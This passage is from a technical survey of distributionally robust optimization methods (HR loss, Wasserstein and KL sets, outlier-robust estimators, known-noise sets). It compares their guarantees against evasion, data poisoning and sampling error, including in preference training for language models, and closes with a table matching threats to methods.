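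If the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data, the calculation is a finite convex problem. This covers the absolute error of a linear model, but generally not the cross-entropy of a neural network. Developers can match the published bounds without knowing every parameter of the corruption, but they need to know the size of the small shifts and either $\epsilon$ or the variance limit, up to a constant factor.

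*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* criticises both this method and the HR loss for treating outliers in the training data as if they were in the test data. It proves that, as $\rho$ approaches zero, this method becomes a variant of CVaR, which gives all its weight to high-loss points.

The criticism and the excess-risk bound are compatible. The bound limits how much harm fake points can do, but the method can still give more weight to a fake point a few standard deviations from the centre.

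Another objection, that the error grows with the dimension of the data, is weaker for linear models because their loss depends on the data only through the prediction and the response, so $k$ is at most 2. However, the computable version of the improved bound assumes that the attacker only adds points, without replacing any, and its sampling term still depends on the full dimension.

### Removing outliers before allowing for a shift

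*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* treats the two stages separately, with robust statistics for outliers in the training data and a $W_1$ ball for changes at test time.

The ball is easy to handle for linear models with absolute error, hinge loss or logistic loss. If labels stay fixed, the worst average loss over a $W_1$ ball of radius $\rho$ around the clean distribution is

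$$\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}[\ell(w,Z)]+\rho\,\zeta\lVert w\rVert,$$

where $w$ contains the model's coefficients and $\zeta$ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the prediction. A penalty on the coefficients thus covers the whole test-time shift. What remains is to minimise an average over clean data with only contaminated data available.

Each update of the coefficients needs a weighted average of the training inputs. One extreme fake input could move an ordinary average anywhere, so the algorithm uses a robust estimate instead. It also updates a second set of variables, one per training point, using the raw data. The analysis shows that fake points can disturb only their own variables, which the algorithm then treats as outliers when it next estimates the average.

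If the clean inputs have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, the final error in the worst-case loss is of order $\sigma\zeta\lVert w^*\rVert\sqrt\epsilon$, where $w^*$ is the best set of coefficients. The required sample size is of order $d/\epsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, $d/\epsilon$ is 2,000. The number of updates grows only as $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, and computing the fastest robust averages takes little more time than reading the data a few times.

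For a linear model whose clean inputs have bounded variance, this defence is a better choice than the HR loss. It handles outliers and test-time shifts directly, but it needs a sample large enough to keep sampling error small.

### Other ways to join transport and divergence

Bennouna and colleagues present the HR loss as one example of a general recipe, in which the divergence matches the required statistical guarantee and the transport distance matches the corruption. For example, the Pearson divergence could replace KL if a slower fall in the failure probability is acceptable, and a Wasserstein distance could replace the LP distance if only the average noise is bounded. Some methods combine a divergence with a transport distance without following this recipe, and the divergence can serve quite different purposes.

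*Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) adds a divergence to adversarial training in order to regularise the attacker. The attacker chooses a distribution of perturbations for each training point and pays a penalty if it differs from random noise spread evenly over $\mathcal N$. With KL as the divergence and $\tau$ as the strength of the penalty, the objective works out as

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tau\log\mathbb E_{\delta}\Big[e^{\ell(\theta,z_i+\delta)/\tau}\Big],$$

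where $\delta$ is uniform on $\mathcal N$. A very small $\tau$ gives ordinary adversarial training, and a very large one gives training on random noise.

Suppose 10% of the permitted perturbations raise the loss on an image to 2 and the rest leave it at 0.2. The objective for this image is 0.61 at $\tau=1$ and 1.77 at $\tau=0.1$. If only one perturbation in a million raises the loss to 2, the objective at $\tau=0.1$ falls to 0.62, but a determined attacker would still cause a loss of 2.

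The method therefore covers evasion only, and less strictly than adversarial training. Its divergence does not account for a small sample, because every training point keeps its weight of $1/n$. Drawing random perturbations is one way to estimate the objective, and it takes little compute if damaging perturbations are common. If they are rare, the estimate requires a great many draws or a guided search such as PGD.

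Smoothed f-divergence DRO has the opposite purpose. Liu and colleagues, in their work on smoothed divergences, combine KL with a small LP or Wasserstein movement so that a KL guarantee can hold for continuous data. The objective is the worst average loss over all $Q$ for which some $P'$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{LP}(D_n,P')\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{KL}(P',Q)\le r.$$

This is the HR ambiguity set with $\alpha=\delta$ and a perturbation radius of $\delta$. It covers sampling error, and $\delta$ is a small technical allowance rather than an estimate of an attack. The LP version takes as much computation as the HR loss. Developers who face no attacker can use it with two parameters instead of three.

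A further possibility is to charge transport and reweighting to one budget. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) concerns sets of this kind. An attacker can reweight the training points, move them, or do some of each, as long as the total price is within the radius. With KL for reweighting and a price $c(z,z')$ for moving a point from $z$ to $z'$, the worst-case loss for a radius $R$ takes the form

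$$\min_{\lambda>0}\ \lambda R+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\tilde\ell_i/\lambda}\Big),\qquad \tilde\ell_i=\max_{z'}\ \ell(\theta,z')-\lambda c(z_i,z').$$

Each evaluation again needs one attack per point, but the attack has a distance penalty instead of a fixed limit. Developers tune only one budget, the radius, so they cannot limit evasion and reweighting separately. If evasion uses 0.03 and reweighting uses 0.05, a radius of 0.08 covers both, but it also lets the attacker use all 0.08 for evasion.

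Reweighting can be treated as a form of transport if each data point carries its weight as an extra coordinate, so that changing the weight is also a move with a penalty. This puts many ambiguity sets in a common framework, but the developers still have to choose the penalties, which determine the threats the set covers. The penalties also affect how difficult the calculation is, because the attacker may have to search over points and weights together.

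Another method meant to reduce the influence of outliers uses unbalanced optimal transport, which penalizes adding or removing mass instead of forbidding it. The method also subtracts a penalty based on prior knowledge of which data are doubtful. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* reports that this method did better in experiments than both Wasserstein DRO and outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, but has no explicit bound on its estimation error.

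### When the noise distribution is known

All these methods can be needlessly pessimistic if developers know how the noise arises. Manufacturers publish the error distributions of many sensors, and organisations sometimes add noise using a public formula to protect people's privacy. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (Farokhi, 2023) uses this information for data with finitely many possible values. Its ambiguity set contains every clean distribution that would be within a small total variation distance of the observed data after the known noise was applied.

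Suppose a survey of 10,000 people flips each yes-or-no answer with probability 0.2 to protect privacy, and 44% of the recorded answers are "yes". If the true share of "yes" answers is $p$, the expected recorded share is $0.2+0.6p$, so the best estimate is $p=0.4$. Farokhi's formula gives a total variation radius of about 0.027 at 95% confidence, which allows true shares from about 35.5% to 44.5%. A total variation ball with $\alpha=0.2$ would allow anything from 24% to 64%.

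Farokhi's radius also shrinks to zero as data accumulate, because the calculation removes the average effect of the noise. Finding the worst case means solving a linear program, which is easy for a moderate number of possible values. The method does not suit photographs, which have too many possible values, or an attacker who does not follow a published formula.

### Training language models on human preferences

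*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* lists the pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment of language models among the uses of DRO. In alignment training with human preferences, each data point is a request, two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. A common loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other.

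In preference learning, small changes in wording are a form of evasion, wrong or malicious choices by annotators are poisoning, and a limited number of comparisons causes statistical error. A Wasserstein set covers changes in wording only if the distance between texts reflects their meaning. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by one word, but a person may prefer a completely different answer for each.

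A KL set covers sampling error and changes in the mix of requests. It can also cover some wrong choices on questions where people genuinely disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer and corruption lowers the recorded share to 75%, the KL divergence from the records to the true preferences is only 0.007. If 99.9% prefer it and the recorded share is 94.9%, the same five-point drop gives a divergence of about 0.15. A small radius would therefore cover corruption much better on controversial questions than on those where nearly everyone agrees.

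Deciding whether to give suspicious points more weight or remove them is especially difficult for preference data. If $m=3$, a comparison has a loss of about 0.05, which rises to 3.05 if somebody reverses the recorded preference. Worst-case weighting would give the reversed comparison more influence. Trimming would remove it, but also remove sincere minority preferences that look the same.

Neither a plain Wasserstein set nor a plain KL set has separate limits for all three threats. An HR loss could provide these limits if developers chose a suitable perturbation set for text and capped the loss, which otherwise has no upper limit. It is unclear whether any published preference-training method does this. Many such methods include a KL penalty, but it usually keeps the model's answers close to an earlier version's and does not account for errors in the preference data.

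### From threat to method

The choice depends as much on what the developers know about the clean data as on the threats. They should use a stronger assumption only if they can defend it, for example with hand-checked data or a sensor's specification. They should also decide whether they need an upper bound on the loss or just an accurate model, because a method that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other.

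| Threat | What the developers can assume | Method to try first | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded change to each test input | Clean training data, with some validation data to spare | Adversarial training with early stopping | One attack per image at each update, and no bound on test loss |
| The same, but training must run for a fixed number of epochs | Clean training data | Adversarial training with a KL term | The benefit may be small under strong attacks |
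| Changes to test inputs with a bounded average size | A sensible distance between data points | Wasserstein DRO | Does not limit the change to a single input |
| Sampling error alone | Independent data points | KL-DRO, or the smoothed version for a guarantee covering all models | The smoothed guarantee needs a great deal of data in high dimensions |
| Outliers in one-dimensional measurements | A known symmetric, log-concave shape | Huber's estimator | Protects an estimate of the centre, not a general model |
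| Training outliers and an average shift at test time | Bounded variance of the inputs and a linear model | The algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* | No guarantee for neural networks |
| Outliers and small average shifts, with a loss that may be unbounded | Bounded variance and a suitable convex reformulation | Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, from Nietert and colleagues | Fake points near the centre can still gain weight |
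| Random noise in the training data | Known noise distribution and few possible values | The total variation set of Farokhi | Unsuitable for images or unpredictable attackers |
| Mistaken labels | Similar inputs nearly always have the same correct label | Trimming or a loss designed for noisy labels | Can discard rare but genuine cases |
| A handful of altered training points | A strict limit on their number, and enough data to train many models | Deep partition aggregation | Did badly in the CIFAR-10 test, where far more labels were wrong |
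| Bounded evasion, arbitrary corruption and sampling error together | Limits on each threat and on the loss, but no known structure in the clean data | The HR loss | Pessimistic, with three parameters to choose and no guarantee for the estimate used to train neural networks |
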